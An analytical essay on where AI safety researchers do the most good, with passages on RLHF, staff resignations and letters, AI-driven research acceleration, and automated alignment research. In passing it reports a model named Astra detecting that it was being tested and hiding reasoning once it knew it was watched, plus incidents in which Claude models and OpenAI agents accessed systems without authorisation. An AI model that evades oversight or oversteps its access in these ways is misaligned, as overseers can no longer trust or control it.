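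The fifth row represents the argument that someone less careful would take the job if she refused. Both people would add the same capability, so w cancels out and she makes a difference of 6 whether w is 0.5 or 5. People who disagree about how dangerous AI is could therefore agree that she should accept. But the argument assumes that the company will fill the post. If careful candidates are scarce and she refuses, the company may leave it empty for a year. The fourth row would then apply for that year, and joining would do harm.

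The safety gain also depends on what the company does with the researcher's work. If it adopts only half of what the researcher in the first row recommends but keeps all the added capability, s falls to 5 and the value of her work falls from 4 to −1. Rivals can have the same effect by copying the profitable part of a method and leaving out the safeguards.

### Reinforcement learning from human feedback

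The longest dispute about safety research that also advances AI capabilities concerns reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of outputs, and a second model learns to predict which one they will prefer. Developers then train the main model to produce outputs that the second model scores highly. In *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues used about 900 comparisons to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip. They wanted to train machines to do things that people can recognise but can't easily specify.

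The method turned out to be very good at making chatbots useful. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues reported in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) that people preferred a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way to the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters. OpenAI used the same approach for ChatGPT, which it released later that year.

Christiano defended the work in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023), arguing that training models to imitate good answers works nearly as well as RLHF, so companies would have produced useful chatbots anyway. He also thought that holding back would have hidden what models could already do, and so led to a more sudden jump later. Critics such as Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, replied that ChatGPT had attracted investment and provoked competitors. Both sides accepted that RLHF made models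 more useful, but they disagreed about what would have happened without it and how much harm came from making them useful sooner.

Later experiments tested whether reinforcement learning creates new abilities or only brings out existing ones. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared models before and after training on problems with checkable answers. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the originals solved more problems given many attempts. *ProRL* (Liu and colleagues, 2025) trained a model for longer and reported that it solved problems the original never did. Neither study trained models on human preferences, so the results bear only indirectly on RLHF.

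*The Leaderboard Illusion* reports that training on Chatbot Arena data raised a model's win rate without improving its score on general knowledge. This suggests that preference training adds more to a model's appeal than to its ability. That is only partly reassuring for someone worried about the AI race, because revenue from appealing models pays for training the next ones.

### What safety scores reveal about side effects

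*Safetywashing*, by Ren and colleagues, is often cited in this dispute, but its correlations do not measure how much a safety researcher's work adds to capabilities. The 82.2% correlation for its ethics benchmark means only that more capable models tend to do better on the ethics test.

Measuring c requires training the same model with and without a safety method, then testing both versions for general ability. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) did this by adding documents about well-behaved AI to a model's training data. Misaligned choices fell from 45% to 9%, with a small loss of general ability. *Safety Tax* (Huang and colleagues, 2025) found that safety training after reasoning training made models safer but worse at reasoning.

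In both cases c was negative, so the lost capability adds to the benefit in the sum. But a company may see that loss as a reason not to use the method. It may adopt a safety method only if the method also improves capability modestly, so a researcher who insists on methods with no effect on capability may find that her s is zero as well.

Newer models may also score well on a safety test because they are capable enough to recognise it, a problem that the 2024 correlations could not show. According to Luisa Rodriguez (2026) of 80,000 Hours, researchers who tested OpenAI's model Astra found that it could recognise about half the time that it was being tested. When told that someone was reading its chain of thought, the written record of its reasoning, it wrote down much less. The testers told OpenAI that they couldn't tell whether Astra was safe, and OpenAI released it anyway.

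### Companies that moved their own staff

OpenAI's Superalignment team started in July 2023 under Ilya Sutskever, then chief scientist, and Jan Leike. OpenAI gave the team four years to find a way to control superhuman AI and promised it 20% of the compute the company had already secured.

Part of its early work was *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023), which studied whether people could supervise a model more capable than themselves. The team had a small model stand in for the human supervisor and label examples for training GPT-4. GPT-4 outperformed the small model, and on language tasks it came close to the level of GPT-3.5. A method like this could help people control a superhuman model, but it could also help a company train skilled models where good labels are scarce.

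Sutskever and Leike both left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team and moved its remaining members to other groups. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had struggled to get compute. Their experience shows how much a safety researcher's output depends on promises the employer can break. But OpenAI lost more than the field did, because Leike continued similar work at Anthropic.

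Anthropic, by contrast, said it had temporarily moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work during a company-wide push, according to eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Tightens Claude Security After Agents Access Live Systems*. That push came before Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 31, 2026), which followed three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorized access to real computer systems.

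The 150 engineers outnumber the 119 full-time safety staff whom Glass.ai had found at Anthropic in March, and make up about 3% of the whole company. No fellowship could supply that many experienced engineers so quickly. Society probably lost little, too, if they would otherwise have been matching competitors' features.

But these 150 engineers should not be counted as safety researchers. They came from product work, so the move may not have slowed capability research. Reliability work includes keeping the service running, which customers would have wanted anyway. The move was also temporary, so the engineers may be back on their old projects by now.

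### Trying to change a decision from inside

Alex Turner, who worked on AI safety at Google DeepMind, describes in detail how he tried to influence the company in *Why I left Google DeepMind* (Turner, 2026). His campaign concerned immigration enforcement and military uses of AI, not extinction, but it tests whether a respected researcher can change a commercially important decision. Turner didn't expect Google to care if 100 ordinary research engineers resigned, but he thought the resignations of ten people who were hard to replace, or even one, might be enough.

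Turner focused on Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, and collected about 250 colleagues' signatures on a petition to him. Dean signed a court brief supporting Anthropic, which the Pentagon was punishing for refusing to drop its limits on autonomous weapons and surveillance. Turner also wrote a 25-page proposal with contract terms that Google could offer the military, and DeepMind's chief executive passed it to senior policy staff. Google then signed a deal that, by Turner's account, had weaker restrictions than OpenAI's, and he left.

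Turner estimates that he may have made the Pentagon hesitate. Dean had also left Google by August 2026, but Turner knows of no public evidence that the deal was the reason.

Staff at OpenAI have had reason to be cautious since that autumn, when the company fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, in simultaneous meetings. The three described the reasons they were given, which Wiblin thought were weak and probably pretexts. OpenAI said there had been a more serious breach of trust but would not give details. According to Wiblin, the Wall Street Journal's reporting suggests that the firings resulted from a leak investigation. If so, they don't prove that OpenAI punishes safety research, but colleagues who can't find out what the three were accused of may still decide to say less.

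AI companies have sometimes made partial concessions under pressure. Anthropic privately circulated a draft federal AI bill, and when it leaked, critics objected that it would stop US states from halting a dangerous model. Anthropic agreed to rewrite the part limiting state laws, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, accepted that the company could have handled the matter better. When Wiblin wrote, Anthropic had not offered to let states keep the power to stop training or deployment.

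These cases suggest that insiders have more influence over how a company builds a model than over whether it releases the model or whom it sells to. The sample is biased, though, because people who fail and leave can write about it, while someone who persuaded her managers to delay a launch usually can't tell anybody.

### The staff letter

On July 28, 2026, more than 1,200 employees of frontier companies published "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to support an international effort to build "the technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace the frontier" of automated AI development. They worried that AI systems might soon design their own successors faster than people could understand or control. Nolan (2026) notes in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that they did not ask any company to slow down at that point. Peter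 Wildeford of the AI Policy Network told her that many signatories he had spoken to did not want a pause.

Mowshowitz reproduces a count from the day of publication in which 9.8% of staff at Anthropic had signed, compared with 3.3% at OpenAI and 1.9% at Google and DeepMind. The staff totals came from LinkedIn and include salespeople and lawyers, so the share among researchers was probably higher. Amodei and several co-founders also signed, so Anthropic employees took little risk by signing, and the gap doesn't necessarily mean that they are three times as worried as OpenAI's employees.

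OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said his company had helped shape its language, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Anthropic had already called in June for a globally coordinated way to pause development. The letter is therefore poor evidence that employees can get companies to do something they don't want to do.

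Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which regards superintelligence as likely to kill everyone, thought the letter was too soft. He objected that readers would take "emerging risks" to mean models breaking into computer systems, when many signatories meant the end of humanity. Mowshowitz agreed that the wording was deliberately ambiguous but approved of it because a blunter letter would have attracted fewer signatures.

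The letter made it harder to claim that only outsiders worry about the pace of AI. It also gave companies a statement they could all support without fearing that a rival would gain from it. It didn't require any of them to change a training schedule. Altman said he had already discussed the need for pacing with White House officials.

### Two resignations

Jacob Coxon announced his resignation on September 8, 2026, in posts accusing Anthropic and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives". He had spent three years at the two companies, including only four months at Anthropic, and left before any of his shares vested. Mint reports that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat competitors, but he feared that the pressure to race would lead companies to skip steps later.

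Robert O'Callahan left Google DeepMind later the same month. He had worked on hardware design tools in a team developing chips to make AI faster and cheaper. In *AI And Jesus In Late 2025* (O'Callahan, 2025), he had already written that he believed AI would most likely be disastrous, and that he had spent part of a three-week trip to DeepMind's offices discussing the danger with colleagues. He also signed "Pacing the Frontier" (O'Callahan, 2026, in *Eyes Above The Waves*). He therefore tried to influence people from inside the company for at least ten months before he gave up.

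His stated reasoning closely follows the test above. Infobae's *Un trabajador de Google abandona su puesto por temor a una IA* (2026) quotes him as saying that millions of people contribute to speeding up AI, so his effect was minimal, though not zero because some of his skills are uncommon. He considered whether he could do good from inside DeepMind and judged the effect insignificant. According to Financial Express' *'Want future work to be pro-human'*, he also found it practically impossible to move to a Google project that did not accelerate AI.

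Neither man worked in safety research, and neither moved into it.

| Person | Work at the company | Next step announced |
|---|---|---|
| Jacob Coxon | Pretraining at OpenAI and Anthropic | Leaving the industry |
| Robert O'Callahan | Tools for chip design at DeepMind | Debugging tools, and advocacy in New Zealand |
| Josh Engels | Safety research at DeepMind | Studying misalignment at METR |
| Bilal Chughtai | Safety research at DeepMind | Helping more people reduce catastrophic risk |

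O'Callahan next plans to study how AI agents debug code and whether better tools could help them do it better. This work might help people check what agents have done, or it might only make the agents more capable.

Engels, who left a safety research job at DeepMind, is the clearest case of someone redirecting his talent without leaving the field. Free Press Journal's *'AI Has The Potential To Kill Us All'* reports that he turned down offers from Anthropic and OpenAI and joined METR, the non-profit that tests AI models. He gave up an employee's access to DeepMind's models and gained the freedom to ask publicly whether the industry's safeguards are adequate.

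The dates of these departures don't fit well with news reports that presented them as a wave that began with Coxon. Engels left DeepMind before Coxon resigned, but announced it three weeks after leaving. O'Callahan said that he had chosen his date long before because of a backpacking trip, and that the timing was a coincidence. The attention Coxon got may have encouraged people to explain departures already under way.

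### Public attention and the pace of development

Coxon's posts drew more than 125 million views. People who resigned earlier had made similar accusations, including Steven Adler, who called the race a "very risky gamble" in Nolan (2025), *Another OpenAI researcher quits*. Coxon spoke two months after OpenAI's agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, which gave many people a recent example of what he was warning about.

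Politicians reacted within days. Senator Bernie Sanders said he would introduce legislation to pause AI development. Mowshowitz reports that Soares, who used to struggle to get lawmakers' attention, went to Washington to meet one representative and spoke to about six. The pollster David Shor found that the importance voters gave to AI rose as much in one week as in the previous year. AI still ranked only 22nd of 39 issues, about level with crime.

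It is hard to say how much of this Coxon caused. The Senate hearing on rogue AI that autumn was largely about the Hugging Face attack, and a book had worried at least one representative before any of these events. Amodei called for slower development a few days after Coxon left, but he had signed the staff letter in July.

No published measurement shows that the letter or the resignations slowed development. OpenAI paused some training in 2026, but that was after the Hugging Face attack and after it found that Astra was extremely good at hacking. In late October, Rodriguez was still asking why the industry wasn't slowing down.

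The direct effect of losing one person is probably tiny. If 500 researchers contribute equally to a company's progress and it takes three months to replace one of them, the company loses 3/500 of a month of progress, or a little over four hours. If that person was ten times as productive as the average, it loses just under two days. Coxon said that his resignation would not slow the race on its own.

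Resignations could have a larger effect through recruitment, the mechanism Wiblin describes. This could be tested with the companies' hiring records. If Coxon's warning made researchers reluctant to join Anthropic, the share of candidates accepting its offers should have fallen after September 8, and fallen further than at companies he had not criticised. Anthropic's staff grew rapidly over the year to September, but that doesn't show whether the warning had an effect, because only the last three weeks of that year came after he resigned.

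## Is human talent still what safety research lacks?

A company loses little when one of its 500 researchers resigns, and it will lose even less if AI systems can do her job. The same systems might also do safety research, and the field could then need chips more than new researchers. By late 2026, AI was doing much of the programming in AI research, but people still chose most of the problems and judged the results.

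### Ideas, engineering and checking

Suppose a research project needs 20 days of working out what to test, 80 days of engineering and 20 days of checking whether the result is real. A team has two senior researchers, who do the thinking and the checking, and two engineers. Everyone works 200 days a year. The researchers have time for ten projects a year, but the engineers have time for only five, so the team finishes five.

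If AI makes engineering ten times faster, each project needs only 8 days of engineering and the team finishes ten projects a year. The speedup reduces the gain from adding a third engineer from 2.5 projects a year to zero and raises the gain from adding a third researcher from zero to five.

| Work that AI does | Projects a year | A third engineer adds | A third researcher adds |
|---|---|---|---|
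| None | 5 | 2.5 | 0 |
| Engineering, ten times faster | 10 | 0 | 5 |
| Engineering and checking, both ten times faster | 18 | 0 | 9 |
| Everything, without people | depends on compute | 0 | 0 |

Economists call two inputs complements if having more of one makes the other more valuable, and substitutes if one can replace the other. In safety research, AI replaces engineers first and makes senior researchers more valuable, until it can do their work too. A senior researcher's value could rise for several years and then fall sharply.

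The example is too rigid in one way, because it doesn't let the team trade one kind of work for another. When engineering is cheap, a researcher can test six ideas instead of thinking hard about which is best. Thomas Kwa (2026), who works at METR, tried to work out how much this flexibility matters, though he notes that some of his colleagues disagree with his conclusions. He started from Anthropic's report that its staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as they had in 2021–2024. His simplest model is

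research output = (amount of code)^β × (amount of other work)^(1 − β)

Here β is the share of time that researchers spent coding before AI. If that share was half and AI helps only with coding, eight times as much code makes a researcher √8, or about 2.8, times as productive.

Kwa then varied how easily code could replace other work. If it could not replace any, researchers would have had no reason to write more than twice as much code, so the eightfold increase seems to rule out a strict bottleneck. Across a wide range of assumptions that allowed some replacement, the estimate stayed between 2.75 and 2.91.

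Anthropic says in *When AI builds itself* that the eightfold increase in code almost certainly overstates the real gain. AI may use more lines to do the same job, and people ask it for programs they wouldn't have bothered to write themselves. Kwa roughly corrects for longer code, and for AI helping less with the most important code, and gets a gain of about 1.8 to 2.1 times, though his central guess is 2.5.

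Raising researchers' productivity also speeds up research by a smaller factor, because experiments need compute as well as labour and the researchers still have to share the same chips. Kwa cites a formula from Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research in which a 2.8-fold gain in productivity speeds up research as a whole by only about 1.8 times.

### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

METR staff worked at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29, 2026, to find out how much AI was speeding up the company's research. They saw test scores for unreleased models, records of training compute and headcount, and internal staff surveys, and held about 15 interviews. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) estimates that the work took the equivalent of two and a half full-time people. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models for the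 work.

Anthropic could remove any non-public information from the published version of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to the report, the company removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that this made METR's work harder to check. In a reply quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he said the details were commercially sensitive and could show competitors how to go faster. That reason is plausible, but the removals leave the public relying on METR's judgement.

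METR based its main estimate on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark scores into one number. METR estimated that the scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable ways of analysing the scores gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9.

When METR included models from other developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. One possible reason is that Anthropic's older models were better than their scores suggested, which would make the recent rise look steeper than it was. Another is that Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do. METR judged overall that the pace had doubled, but it would not have been surprised by a true figure of 1.3 or 3.

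METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the speedup by October, though other causes probably mattered more in late 2025. If progress is 1.9 times as fast as before, AI contributes about 0.7 of the extra 0.9 and everything else contributes about 0.2, so Anthropic would have been progressing at about 1.2 times its old rate without AI. With the lower estimate of 1.4, AI would add only about 0.3.

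Staff told METR that AI mostly worked as an assistant. It could not yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own, though researchers saw early signs that it might soon. This resembles the middle rows of the table, where AI makes an experienced researcher more valuable. If she is worth twice as much to a frontier company, moving her into safety research could also matter twice as much, provided AI helps her as much there.

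METR's measure is least informative on that last point. Its benchmarks mostly contain tasks with clear answers, and Anthropic's models score near the maximum on many of them. METR had also planned to check how Anthropic divided its compute between capability and safety research, but Anthropic dropped that part of the assessment midway.

Anthropic has promised to make its models harder to steal and to monitor its own AI development more closely by the time AI doubles its rate of progress. The company told investors it might soon reach that point. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, thinks it already has. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the models it had in July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but said they might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.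 Cotra works at METR but did not take part in that assessment or see the unredacted report. If she is right, Anthropic needs more security and monitoring staff now, whatever AI does to its demand for other engineers.

### Why a twelvefold gain is hard to believe

Anthropic employees who used its most capable internal model said they were on average about 12 times as productive as without AI, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. Staff had reported half that gain a few months earlier, with an older model. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR treated these answers as very weak evidence, because people had answered informal Slack polls without much thought and because individual gains are not the same as gains for the whole company.

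An employee may also be thinking only of the tasks that AI helps with. If 60% of her work becomes 12 times faster and the rest stays the same, she finishes everything in 45% of the time, so she is only 2.2 times as productive. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* proposes a stricter reading of such claims, in which a fourfold gain means that the company would be just as happy to give up AI if its technical staff could do everything, including meetings and thinking, four times as fast. Few people answering a quick poll will have made that comparison.

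People can even be wrong about whether AI helps them at all. In early 2025 METR randomly chose which tasks experienced open-source programmers could use AI on. The programmers thought AI had made them about 20% faster, but tasks took 19% longer when they were allowed to use it. By February 2026, METR (2026) thought AI was probably speeding programmers up, but it could no longer measure the effect well. It had cut participants' pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which changed who took part, and some programmers were running several AI agents at once.

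Surveys can also be falsely reassuring. In early 2026, Anthropic cited one as evidence that its models posed little risk of automating research. METR (2026) criticised the survey's small sample and wording, and found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no".

The twelvefold figure also conflicts with the benchmark results. If every researcher at Anthropic were 12 times as productive, Greenblatt's formula would imply that progress was almost four times as fast, which is above the highest figure METR thought plausible.

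### AI systems as safety researchers

In August 2026 Anthropic published a study of AI agents that do alignment research, which it calls automated alignment researchers. The study covered ten failures, and for seven of them it compared the agents' work with ideas from 28 human researchers. Seven cases are too few to compare agents and people across alignment research as a whole, and having ideas is only the first part of a project. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in showing that its models can do research.

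The results were worse when outside researchers judged complete projects. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 unpublished research questions from NeurIPS authors. The agents did all the engineering, but the NeurIPS authors rejected both finished projects. Another run on one of the questions, using OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, ended similarly.

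Two projects are a very small sample. Authors may also judge an answer to their own question too harshly if they would have approached it differently, and Anthropic has since released stronger models. But the pattern matches what METR heard at Anthropic, where AI helped most with carrying out research that people had planned. It also suggests that safety organisations should be careful about hiring people only to write code to a clear specification, since the agents managed that work by themselves.

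Checking an AI agent's work may be harder to automate in safety research than in capability research. An engineer who asks an agent to make training faster can check the result by timing the next training run. A researcher who asks an agent for a test of whether a model is lying may have no independent way to know which answers are lies. If the test is faulty, she may think a dangerous model is safe. An agent built from the same model it is studying could also share that model's blind spots, or have a reason to hide them.

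Even an imperfect automatic check would help, though. Suppose agents produce 100 plausible safety results a year, of which 20 are correct. Two people who each take 20 days to check a result can check 20 a year between them. If they choose at random, they will confirm about four correct ones. If a program first throws out three-quarters of the wrong results and keeps all the correct ones, half of what remains is correct, and the same two people will confirm about ten.

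In this example, AI has increased the demand for people who can recognise a good result. These are mostly experienced researchers, who are already in short supply. A third checker would add five confirmed results a year, but a new graduate who cannot yet tell a sound result from a flawed one would add none.

### Where the extra compute should come from

If AI agents do more of the research, the amount of safety research will depend more on how much compute they get. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026), Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, asks whether a company should take that compute from its customers or from capability research.

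Gan's model covers the period from when a company has AI that can automate coding to when its AI outperforms the best human experts. At full speed this takes 18 months. During that time the company uses 50% of its compute for capability research, 5% for safety research and 45% for customers. A regulator wants to lower the chance that people lose control of AI, but it can't take too much compute away from customers or delay any new capability by more than 12 months.

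Part of the danger builds up every month that a powerful model exists, because the model has repeated chances to do harm. The rest comes with each gain in capability, however slowly the company makes it. Safety research produces knowledge that reduces both kinds of danger from then on, so earlier research provides protection for longer.

Taking compute from customers gives them a worse service without slowing capability research. If the compute comes from capability research instead, safety researchers get more time before each new level of capability, but people are exposed to the current AI models for longer. In the main version of the model, the speed of research is proportional to the square root of its compute, so halving capability research's share would slow it to about 71% of its previous speed.

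The better source of compute depends mainly on what happens to the chips when capability research is finished. If they can all serve customers, the customers' share rises from 45% to 95%, and each month of delay hurts them a lot, so customers should give up some compute earlier. If none can, a delay does little harm, and capability research should give up compute as well. In the main version, the answer changes when customers' later share is 63.5%.

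At the baseline limit on lost service, customers give up the equivalent of about two months' service. If the company takes compute only from customers and uses more of it for safety early on, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 51%. If the chance starts at 25%, it falls to 14%. Cutting capability research as well would lower the chance by less than one more percentage point.

Gan's conclusion changes if capability research starts with more than about 64% of the compute. According to one frontier company's 2026 accounts, at least 73% of its compute spending went to uses other than serving customers. Gan infers that such a company should take safety compute from capability research even if customers could later use every chip. But the 73% also includes safety research and internal use, so capability research's share could be below 64%.

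These percentages are not forecasts. Gan took the risk levels from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and assumed how much safety research would reduce them. In the model, the danger ends when AI surpasses the best experts, although many people who worry about AI would expect it to be greatest then. The model accounts for competitors only through the 12-month limit on delay, so it cannot show what happens if one company slows down and another does not.

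Most importantly for talent allocation, the model leaves out people and assumes that a share of compute turns into safety knowledge by itself. That would be a good approximation if AI agents could plan and check their own safety research, but the NeurIPS authors' verdicts suggest that agents could not reliably do so in mid-2026. If a company doubles its safety compute while the same ten people have to choose every experiment and judge every result, much of the added compute may be of little use.

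### Nine useful months

Safety research may need experienced people now but far fewer of them later. In a November 2026 post, Luisa Rodriguez of 80,000 Hours appealed to people who think superintelligence may be only a year or two away. She asked them to plan a move into AI safety that week and apply for several jobs before Christmas, even if it meant leaving important work on global health or animal welfare.

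Rodriguez relayed a calculation by Claire Zabel, who leads Coefficient Giving's grantmaking for scenarios with little time left. If one year is left and a person needs three months to learn the field, find a job and get up to speed, they have nine useful months. Waiting one month before starting leaves eight, a loss of 11%.

Zabel recommends three kinds of work: influencing AI companies as an employee or outside campaigner, working on policy that can change quickly, and doing safety research that can produce useful results soon. She also thinks speaking up may be the most valuable thing an employee of a frontier company can do. Companies will be less afraid of losing staff as AI takes over employees' jobs, so employees may have more influence now than they ever will again.

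The researcher Nikola Jurkovic has similarly argued for moving people into policy and outside assessment of AI companies. METR's work at Anthropic illustrates how much a few assessors can do in a short time. It took two and a half people 11 weeks, or about half a year of one person's work. Rodriguez reports in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that the findings changed the minds of some experts who had expected AI to take longer to speed up its own development.

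Newcomers would struggle to repeat that success, which depended on METR's staff knowing what data to ask for and how to interpret it. Outside assessors also depend on companies for access, and METR acknowledges that it could lose future access by criticising redactions. New policy advisers take time to become useful as well.

Nine months is also a best case. Rodriguez admits that many people drop out once they see how much work it takes to switch, and that some will apply and hear nothing. If half of those who try find a job, the average is four and a half useful months per person. A newcomer's first work is usually weaker too, so the appeal makes most sense for people who need to learn little, such as security engineers, research managers and experienced policy staff.

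Rodriguez discloses that 80,000 Hours receives much of its money from Coefficient Giving, which also funds some of the groups she recommends. That doesn't make the advice wrong, but a reader who would have to give up a secure job to follow it should look closely at the assumption that only a year is left.

### Forecasters who expect more time

Cotra's extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year, but she calls it naive because it assumes that each speed-up leads to another of the same kind. METR had thought a large acceleration would be surprising, because ideas get harder to find and progress depends on compute as well as labour. It found no bottleneck likely to stop progress over the next 12 months, but it has little confidence in that conclusion, and its view of the possible bottlenecks changed several times during the assessment.

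Some forecasters expected less acceleration. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* gave reasons to doubt Anthropic's March 2025 prediction to the US government that AI matching Nobel Prize winners in most subjects would emerge in late 2026 or early 2027. *METR Time Horizons*, a 2026 post, noted that the length of tasks AI models can complete was growing about tenfold a year, up from about threefold before 2024. It predicted that growth would return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once companies were using a large part of their compute for reinforcement learning and could no longer increase that amount so quickly. Its median estimate was still only three years to artificial general intelligence.

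Other experts doubt that AI research assistants will change the pace much. CSET's *When AI Builds AI* describes a July 2025 workshop where some participants expected automation to speed up AI research dramatically, while others saw it as an ordinary extension of existing software tools.

The METR assessment counts against the more sceptical of these views. Mowshowitz writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. METR's main estimate is well above that range, though its lowest alternative is slightly below it. Rodriguez also mentions the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who said earlier in 2026 that superintelligence was most of a decade away but has since suggested that AI might match the best human researchers within months. These changes of mind make a short horizon more believable, but they also show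 how quickly informed people revise their forecasts, so a career plan that depends on one date could soon be outdated.

### The same choice with ten years left

The table repeats Zabel's calculation for a longer period. Its last column adds the option of training for two years first and then being 50% more productive. All figures are in months of work at the ordinary rate, and switching takes three months in every case.

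| Time left | Switch now | Start a month later | Train for two years, then switch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 9 | 8 | 0 |
| 3 years | 33 | 32 | 14 |
| 10 years | 117 | 116 | 140 |

With ten years left, waiting a month uses up less than 1% of a person's useful time. Waiting a year uses up about 10%, roughly the same as waiting a month when only one year is left. Someone could finish an important project in global health before switching and lose little. Training is worthwhile if more than about six years are left, provided that AI does not learn the same skill first. Because of that risk, learning to choose problems and judge results is a better choice than learning to write code faster.

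Teaching others also becomes more worthwhile when more time is left. Suppose a senior researcher spends a fifth of her time for three years training someone who can then work alone. She gives up about seven months of her own research. If only one year is left, the field loses a fifth of her time that year and gets no independent researcher. If ten years are left, it gains seven years of the trainee's independent work.

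Nobody knows which horizon is right, so people have to weigh both. If one year and ten years are equally likely, switching now gives an average of 63 months of work and training first gives 70. But a month's work may be worth more if the critical decisions are only a year away. In this example, switching now is better if a month is worth more than 2.5 times as much on the short horizon as on the long one.

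People who share the same forecast can reasonably make different decisions. A security engineer with 15 years' experience could be useful within weeks and gains little from more training, so she has good reason to move now. A second-year student probably could not do much in nine months even if she left university tomorrow, so she loses little by planning for the longer horizon.
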